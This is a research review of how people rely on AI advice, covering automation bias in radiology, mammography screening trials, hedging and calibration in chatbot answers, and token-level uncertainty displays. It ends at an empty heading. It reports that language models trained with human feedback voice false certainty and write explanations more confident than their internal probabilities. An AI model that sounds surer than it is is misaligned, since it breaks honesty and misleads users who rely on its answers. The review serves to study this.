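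It is hard to tell in advance which radiologists will benefit from AI assistance. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined 140 of the radiologists and found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who benefited. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) included all 227 and found that their accuracy on yes-or-no judgements about 15 findings rose slightly with the AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation of calibration. This result is tentative, because the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE).

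### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital could instead use the AI's probability to decide who reads each case. For detecting cloudy areas in the lungs, Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Even when they treated a missed disease as very harmful, the best plan sent only about half of the cases to a radiologist, mostly without the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best plan would send many more cases to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

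The calculation considers one finding at a time and assumes that radiologists would read cases as they did in the experiment. But a radiologist who knows that the software handles the easy cases might conclude that every case they receive is suspicious. The experiment also used an old image classifier, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to generative AI.

A large trial in Sweden's breast screening programme tested a cautious version of this idea. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its full results for about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to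 two, because cancer becomes sharply more common at that score (The Hospitalist). The radiologists could see every risk score and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on the suspicious areas.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
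| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one. Together with the sensitivity figures, the interval cancer rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a little from fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers found with the AI might otherwise have appeared only much later, or never caused harm.

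The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the AI, but the uncertainty range is from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with the AI, and it did. ecancer adds that the interim results showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, which one would expect from dropping the second reader for most examinations.

These results are good evidence for the whole procedure, but they don't show what the visible score contributed, because the two groups also differed in the number of readers and the marks on the images. Part of the benefit may come from sending the riskiest examinations to two readers who know the risk is high, and part from marks that draw the eye to a small tumour. A trial of the score itself would give both groups the same number of readers and the same marks, and show the score to only one group. The score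 is also a position on a scale rather than a probability, so a 10 doesn't mean a 10% or a 100% chance of cancer, and a radiologist can't combine it with their own estimate as in the example above.

A smaller study comes closer to testing the display. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women with and without AI support. Half of the women had cancer. With the AI, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately overall and spent more time looking at areas with tumours. Average sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not clearly change. Here too, the AI guided the radiologists to suspicious areas, so the benefit may have come from that guidance rather than from a number.

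### When the AI is wrong

The Swedish figures average over the AI's right and wrong scores. Other researchers have studied the wrong scores separately to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the results by radiologists' level of experience.

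| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from losing a helpful hint, because the baseline is reading with correct suggestions, not reading unaided. The radiologists also had reason to trust the system, which had just been right ten times in a row.

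In a July 2026 study, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assess 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, the readers reassessed the cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity on the cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also looked at those images slightly less closely.

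The AI's false alarms had no such effect. On healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One likely reason is that a reader can inspect a mark and dismiss it, but the AI leaves no mark on a cancer it misses. The software showed only areas with scores of 10 or more, so a reader could not tell an area that scored 9 from one that scored 0. The size of the drop is uncertain because the set contained only 14 missed cancers and far more AI errors than a clinic would see, and the reading with AI always came second.

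Experience seems to protect readers against an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as clear without the false flags, but 23% with them. Moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

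*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found a similar difference in hospital data on radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. They accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Yet later scans were more likely to support their judgment when they overruled a negative result and diagnosed a clot than when they rejected a positive one. Disagreement with the AI fell sharply after its introduction and then levelled off, which could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust it or had stopped questioning it.

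These findings are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists gave the AI too little weight, because anyone who gives an AI some weight will sometimes make an error by following it. In the worked example, the radiologist underweights the AI for the second patient and still moves the wrong way because of it. The settings also differ, since Agarwal and colleagues showed a probability that varied from case to case, while Dratsch and colleagues suggested a single grade after the AI had given a run of right answers.

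Readers sometimes defer less to an AI than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader saw a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Overall accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader, though (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

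### Showing how certain the AI is

Dratsch suggested to RSNA that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias. There is little evidence for this. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found only two studies that tested the effect of telling clinicians how certain an AI was. In one, the information improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI conveyed high certainty. In the other, an explanation alongside an uncertain recommendation helped experts but not non-experts.

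A disease probability can also be uncertain. An AI may output 50% because its training data included thousands of similar X-rays, half of them from patients with the disease, or because it included almost no similar X-rays. The radiologist has more reason to rely on their own reading in the second case, but the number is the same in both. A display could distinguish the two cases by adding a range, such as 45–55% for the first and 10–90% for the second. However, the range would not show how much of the AI's evidence the radiologist had already seen.

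## Uncertainty expressed in words

A chatbot usually shows no percentage, list or risk score beside its answer, so the user has to judge from the wording how likely the answer is to be right. A language model can help by adding a hedge, wording that signals uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". Hedges are short and require no knowledge of probability. They are useful only if they appear mainly on doubtful answers and if readers respond by checking those answers or giving them less weight.

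### What readers infer from an ordinary explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the reader. The researchers used 350 multiple-choice questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o mini. For multiple choice, they took the model's confidence from its token probabilities for the letters A to D. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

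Each model also wrote an explanation of its answer. The researchers recruited 122 people, who each read 40 explanations and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They could not see the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then compared the readers' estimates with the model's confidence on calibration and discrimination:

$$\text{calibration gap} = \text{ECE}_{\text{readers}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{model}}$$

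$$\text{discrimination gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{model}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{readers}}$$

A positive calibration gap means readers' estimates are further from the true accuracy than the model's confidence is. A positive discrimination gap means readers are worse than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
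| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at identifying the right answers. The models' token probabilities contained much more information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations left most of it out.

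The calibration gap is harder to interpret because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so many were difficult. GPT-4o mini got 85% right on a broader sample of 5,000 trivia questions but 63% on those in the experiment. A reader who knew the model's usual accuracy and relied on it would have looked overconfident. But PaLM 2 was about equally accurate on both sets, and its readers still had the highest ECE.

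The prompt may also have made the explanations more persuasive than a typical chatbot reply. It gave the model the answer the model had chosen and asked it to explain that answer, even when the model had given it a low probability. In a normal conversation, the model might have mentioned its doubts or considered another answer.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations in nine versions, combining three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the expression of certainty, in about nine words.

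Readers' confidence followed the wording, as intended, but it also rose with the length of the explanation. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers used length as a shallow cue to accuracy. If so, a model can make its answers more convincing by writing more, whether or not the extra text gives better reasons.

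These AUROC values are low partly because the versions' wording didn't depend on the model's confidence, so "I am sure" appeared as often on low-confidence answers as on high-confidence ones. To estimate the effect of wording that matched the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of the "not sure" version when the model's confidence was at most 65%, the "somewhat sure" version from 65% to 75%, and the "sure" version above 75%.

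With matched wording, the discrimination gap shrank by 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini. Readers' ECE fell for all three models, and for GPT-4o mini it fell below the model's own. These improvements are probably overestimates, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings. For GPT-3.5, the AUROC averaged 0.649 across all the thresholds they tried, still better than the 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

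The matching was also simulated, so no reader saw a series of explanations whose wording consistently matched the model's confidence, and readers could not learn that the hedges were informative. People might use such hedges better with practice, or they might stop noticing them.

Asking a model to sound unsure can change the content of its explanation as well as the tone. In one of the short versions, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure the answer was A, gave a reason, and then named D as the correct answer. That contradiction would make a reader doubt A even without the hedge. In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers had the models rewrite the original explanations at each level of certainty, and the results were similar.

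Matched wording did not improve readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. Like the workers who predicted incomes with the help of confidence scores, they had no better way to find the right answer.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

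Hedges are more useful to people who can look things up. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most of them couldn't have answered from memory. Participants could use any resource, including the internet. One group had no AI, and the other three saw responses from a fictional search assistant, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight responses were wrong.

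The control group saw no hedges. In the other two groups, a randomly chosen half of the responses opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
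| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Reported doing their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly lowered users' agreement and confidence and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller, statistically insignificant effects in the same direction. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on any of these three measures, so the results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. The groups did differ in how much people wanted to use the system, which fell only with first-person hedges. Ratings of the system's ability and integrity barely changed in either group.

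People without the AI got the most answers right, because half of the AI's answers were wrong and nearly everyone without it searched the web. Access to an AI that didn't hedge raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5% on questions the AI got right, but lowered it from 64.7% to 33.0% on questions the AI got wrong.

### Less reliance or better reliance?

Agreement alone can't show whether reliance became more appropriate, so Kim and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis that split the results by whether the AI was right. The table uses their estimates. Its last column measures selection, the difference between how often people followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong.

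| Response | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

Both kinds of hedge reduced reliance on right and wrong answers, but more on wrong ones. The impersonal hedge mostly reduced reliance in general. The share of right answers people followed fell by 11.7 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers fell by 15.2. With the first-person hedge, the share fell by only 3.0 points for right answers and by 8.4 for wrong ones.

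Selection improved even though the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong, probably because they prompted people to check. When a response had a first-person hedge, the share of people who reported doing their own search rose from 23% to 34%. A search tends to confirm a right answer and overturn a wrong one, so even a randomly placed hedge can help. With impersonal hedges, the rise from 19% to 27% was not significant, but people spent significantly longer on hedged questions than on the others.

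However, self-reported and observed verification differed. People said they had based their answer on reading the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of responses, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources. One participant, for example, took a title that matched the AI's answer as confirmation.

The first-person hedges may also have made people more careful with responses that had no hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group got 43.6% right, compared with 33.0% in the control group and 32.8% in the impersonal group. This would explain why the first-person group did better overall, even though the impersonal hedge had a larger effect on the responses that included it. The estimates come from separate statistical models, so small differences between groups could be noise.

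In a product that is wrong less often, random hedges could do harm. Let $q$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, $G$ the accuracy gained by hedging a wrong answer and $L$ the accuracy lost by hedging a right one. A hedge then changes the user's chance of ending up right by

$$qG - (1-q)L,$$

which is positive only when

$$q > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

With the estimates above, the threshold is 3.0 / 11.4, or 26%, for the first-person hedge and 11.7 / 26.9, or 43%, for the impersonal one. If the AI were right 90% of the time, adding first-person hedges at random would lower accuracy on the hedged answers by about 1.9 points, and adding impersonal ones would lower it by about 9 points. These thresholds are rough, because they ignore the time people spend and treat all errors as equally bad.

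### How people read "likely" and similar words

Two people can read the same hedging word as different probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how members of the public in 24 countries read such terms, and found that people interpreted them as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numerical range beside the word brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

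Steyvers and colleagues found only moderate agreement among readers of a model's explanations. They averaged each person's confidence ratings for each of the nine versions and correlated these averages between pairs of people. The mean correlation was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for trivia. Readers generally agreed that "I am sure" expressed more confidence than "I am not sure", but a developer could not assume that everyone would read "somewhat sure" as 70%.

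Readers also disagree about why a model hedges. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges to explain them. Most (102) thought the system had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it found conflicting sources. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to appear more human. Someone who reads a hedge as a legal disclaimer has little reason to treat it as information about that answer.

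The form of the hedge affected these explanations. In the first-person group, 21% blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52%, compared with 41% in the first-person group). This might be why the two hedges affected searching differently. A search could settle the matter if only the AI is unsure, but it may seem pointless if the evidence itself is unclear.

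### Plain statements read as confident ones

Models have seldom hedged unless asked. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023 on 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 prompts. With a basic prompt, no more than 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, the share rose to 65%.

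Across all the other prompts, 20% of answers contained an expression of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained a hedge. The wording was somewhat informative, since 53% of the answers with expressions of certainty were right, compared with 32% of those with hedges. But the expressions of certainty were still badly miscalibrated, because 47% of the answers containing them were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues then tested how people respond to such wording. They showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on it about 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty and about 10% when it was a hedge. Plain statements such as "The answer is" also led to reliance about 90% of the time, so readers treat an answer without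 hedging as a confident one.

Some participants relied on expressions that fell between certainty and doubt, while others did not. Zhou and colleagues warn that frequent use of such phrases could cause more confusion than clarity.

In another game, people saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the AI was right. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and scored nothing for choosing to look up the answer instead. When only the wrong answers contained hedges and only the right ones contained expressions of certainty, people made the right choice 97% of the time.

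Other groups saw five misleading answers among the first 20. The table shows how often people made the right choice.

| Misleading answers | Early rounds | Later rounds, with reliable wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five wrong answers that sounded certain | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

People recovered fully from needless hedges but not from false certainty, a result similar to the lasting caution in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game. Those who saw false certainty also relied more on hedged answers, 9% of the time compared with 3% in the comparison group, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. Each group had only 25 people. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless participants, which probably makes people look better at using hedges than they are.

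### Why training discouraged hedges

Zhou and colleagues traced the shortage of hedges to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose the answer they prefer from each pair. A separate program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the AI system then learns to give the kinds of answers that the reward model scores highly.

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT and LLaMA-2 models at different stages of training. Models that had not been through reinforcement learning from human feedback produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, while models trained with it did the reverse. They also had an open reward model score different phrasings of answers about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

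Reward models typically turn the difference between two scores into a predicted preference,

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. At the average scores for plain statements and hedges, the difference of 5.89 would mean that people prefer the plain statement more than 99% of the time.

The human ratings used to train the reward model show a much milder preference against hedging. Hedges appeared in 4.5% of the answers that raters chose and 5.0% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the raters did not favor certainty itself. In direct comparisons, they preferred hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text that expressed certainty.

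Raters may have rejected hedged answers because the answers were worse, rather than because they were hedged. Someone who rejects "I'm not sure, but perhaps Sydney" might dislike the hedge or might know that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the ratings don't separate these reasons. The reward model's scores are stronger evidence of a penalty on the wording itself, because the researchers tested different phrasings on the same kind of question. However, the scores come from only one reward model, and companies may train theirs differently.

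Even a small penalty for hedging can remove hedges where they are most needed. Suppose a rater gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and takes off 0.1 for a hedge. A model with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 on average without a hedge and 0.2 with one. Hedging lowers the average score by 0.1 however unsure the model is. The reward that Wang and colleagues used for stated confidence has the opposite effect.

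Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which doesn't depend on human ratings. Once a model has given an answer, the text most likely to follow supports that answer. The explanation can then sound more certain than the model's probabilities indicated before it answered.

### Do newer models hedge when they should?

The mismatch between wording and internal confidence seems to have persisted in later models than those Zhou and colleagues tested. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared how decisive models' wording was with how uncertain the models were, and found that the two largely failed to match. Ordinary prompts asking models to express uncertainty helped only a little, but more elaborate instructions, modelled on how people reflect on their own knowledge, improved the match considerably.

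Some leading models of 2026 will respond that they can't answer a question, as GPT-6 Astra often did in the satellite study. Unlike hedging, which gives an answer with a warning to treat it carefully, declining withholds an answer that might have been right. A model could decline the hardest questions and still write too confidently about the rest.

This still seems to happen, since models in Sánchez's test gave high confidence figures for many of their wrong answers. That evidence about hedges is indirect, because the prompt asked for a number, and a model might write cautious sentences around a high number or confident sentences around a low one. The finding that models hedge in no more than 5% of answers dates from 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current products.

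### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including how they should handle uncertainty. OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), five values now underlie the guidance. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

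OpenAI (2025) gave models a more specific rule of thumb in the version published the previous October. They should communicate uncertainty whenever this would, or should, influence what the user does, and be more explicit when a mistake could have serious consequences. The formula for when a hedge is worthwhile supports this approach, since the right threshold depends on how people respond to the hedge and how much harm each kind of error does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

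The new version also drops most of the detailed guidance on style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) says that style should now depend more on what users prefer. That could conflict with honesty about uncertainty if users, like the raters in the training data, prefer answers without hedges. Users can reasonably ask for short answers in plain language, but if a model responds by dropping the hedge from a dose that is uncertain, they lose information they need.

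Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude models should be calibrated and open about their own confidence, which rules out both needless hedging and false certainty. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

Both documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A developer could check compliance by grouping a model's answers by wording, such as "I'm sure", "I think" and no hedge at all, and measuring the share of correct answers in each group. To find out whether readers can judge that accuracy from the wording, the developer would have to ask them how likely each answer is to be correct, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

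## Marking the uncertain parts of an answer

A confidence score or a hedge usually applies to a whole answer, but a long answer can contain one false claim among many true ones. Some interfaces therefore mark individual words, sentences or reasoning steps as uncertain. If the marks fall on the errors, a user could check only the dose in a reply about a medicine, and not the general advice around it.

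In an experiment with eight yes-or-no medical questions, Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed marks help people. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the responses, half of which were wrong, and participants saw them with one of three uncertainty displays or none.

### From token probabilities to shades of red

For the whole-answer display, the model generated an uncertainty percentage, which the interface drew as a red bar. For the reasoning-step display, the model split its response into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and generated an uncertainty value for each. The researchers adjusted these values with an existing calibration method and showed the claims as a diagram of linked boxes.

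The word display used token probabilities. If a word consists of $m$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_m$, its uncertainty is

$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_i\right),$$

and a higher $u$ gives the word a darker red background. Suppose a drug name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.98. The average logarithm is −0.33, which gives an uncertainty of 28% and a pale red. But the model gave the whole name a probability of only 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.37. After the first token, the rest of a long name is nearly certain, so averaging hides much of the doubt. Users could also move a slider to hide marks below a chosen level, and at 50% this name would have no mark at all.

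### More agreement, but no better judgement

| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

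These figures are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between participants and questions. Marked words significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, by about 6 percentage points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so people followed it more but were no better at judging when to follow it. A second set of estimates in the same study is less favourable, with agreement rising by 6 points when the AI was right and 11 when it was wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays.

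The whole-answer and reasoning-step displays significantly lowered people's confidence in their own answers, while marked words did not. People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps also checked less, clicking a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searching the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. The size of the drop in link clicks is doubtful, because the study also reports link-click rates for this group of 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, which can't average to 32%.

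The whole-answer percentages were a fairly good guide to which answers were wrong. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of the four right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. If each of these wrong answers is paired with each of these right ones, the wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 pairs. But the people who saw the percentages were, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some participants said they didn't understand where the percentages came from.

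The displays differed in more than their level of detail, so the results cannot be attributed to detail alone. The word display used token probabilities, while the other two used stated figures. The formats were a bar, a diagram and coloured text, and the diagram also contained arguments that the other groups did not see in that form. Villavicencio and colleagues reply that each level of detail needs its own method and visual form. That is a fair reason to compare displays as products might offer them, but it leaves the effect of detail unknown. A cleaner test would score each claim in an answer once, then show some people the separate scores and others only the average.

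### Improbable words and false claims

Marked words may have failed to help because token probabilities partly measure the choice of wording. The probability of a word is roughly

$$\Pr(\text{word}) = \Pr(\text{claim}) \times \Pr(\text{word} \mid \text{claim}),$$

where the first factor is the chance that the model makes a given claim and the second is the chance that it uses this word to make it. A low result can come from either factor.

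One of the wrong responses in the experiment stated that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug spironolactone for acne. Suppose the model also states, correctly, that the drug lowers hormone levels, and divides its probability for the verb between "reduces" (40%), "lowers" (35%) and "decreases" (25%). If it writes "reduces", that word gets an uncertainty of 60%, even though all three verbs make the same true claim. The word "approved" in the false claim would get an uncertainty of only 3% if the model gave it a probability of 97%. The red shading would then draw the user's attention to a correct verb and away from the error. Marks based on agreement between repeated answers would avoid the problem with synonyms, but would still miss a false claim that the model makes every time.

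The difference between improbable and wrong is especially clear in computer code, because a programmer can run it. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with faulty code from OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task without marks, one with marks on improbable tokens and one with marks on tokens that a programmer would probably edit. To identify the tokens likely to be edited, the researchers had other programmers correct the same code beforehand and marked every token that at least four out of six had changed. Both methods marked about the same amount of text.

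| | No marks | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per task, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests that the final code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Unmarked tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Usefulness of the marks (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

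Marking improbable tokens did not improve any of these measures. The marks often fell on correct code, such as the start of a function or a new variable name. A variable can have many suitable names, so any one of them is improbable. One programmer ignored the marks because they were so frequent that they were "noise".

Programmers were significantly faster when likely edits were marked than when improbable tokens were marked, but the differences in tests passed were not significant. The marks also changed what people edited. Tokens likely to be edited survived 53.5% of the time when unmarked and 35.3% when marked. Marking made little difference for improbable tokens (76.8% against 73.9%).

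However, the marks on likely edits were close to an answer key, since they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A real product would have to predict edits to new code. Even these marks got only a neutral rating for usefulness, partly because they didn't show whether to delete the marked code, change it or add something. In one task, the only mark was on a surplus "0". Deleting it made the code pass every test, but it still failed in a rare case the tests didn't cover.

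Token probabilities may be more useful for numbers than for words. Numbers have few synonyms, so an improbable measurement is more likely than an improbable verb to reflect doubt about a fact. When a number is marked, the user also knows exactly what to look up. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people use an AI search tool to choose between cars by cargo space and length. For one car, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up when the task required the figure with them down. Colour marks based on the model's confidence helped people spot wrong information substantially more often and make better decisions.

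### Less reliance in general

Marks can also make people doubt everything an AI writes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, randomly assigned 400 people to ordinary advice from GPT-4o or one of three altered versions. The first highlighted words in pink if their probability was below about 61% and in red if it was below about 37%. The second always ended with a disclaimer telling people to verify the information. The third gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer.

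Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, before and after seeing the advice. The table covers only the logic questions, in cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Ordinary advice | Highlighting | Disclaimer | Implicit answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 52% | 71% | 58% |
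| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 38% | 44% | 37% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.62 | 1.54 |

Highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced overreliance. People also switched to correct advice less often, but that drop could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio that Bo and colleagues use to measure appropriate reliance. This is weak evidence for disclaimers, because it was the only significant result (p = 0.04) among 12 such comparisons across both tasks and three definitions of reliance on the bean estimates. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups.

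No version improved appropriate reliance on the bean estimates. With highlighting, the share of cases in which people fully adopted helpful advice fell from 47% to 30%. The highlighting group also rated the advice less accurate and less helpful than the ordinary-advice group did. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one.

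Highlighting was unlikely to help much on these tasks. An argument can be invalid even when every word in it is probable, and the researchers asked participants not to consult outside sources, so participants couldn't check the marked words they doubted. The tasks may also explain why highlighting reduced reliance here, while marked words increased agreement on the medical questions. Bo and colleagues' participants had already given their own answer and could return to it, but most people had no answer of their own to a question about a drug's approval.

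### Marks based on a source document

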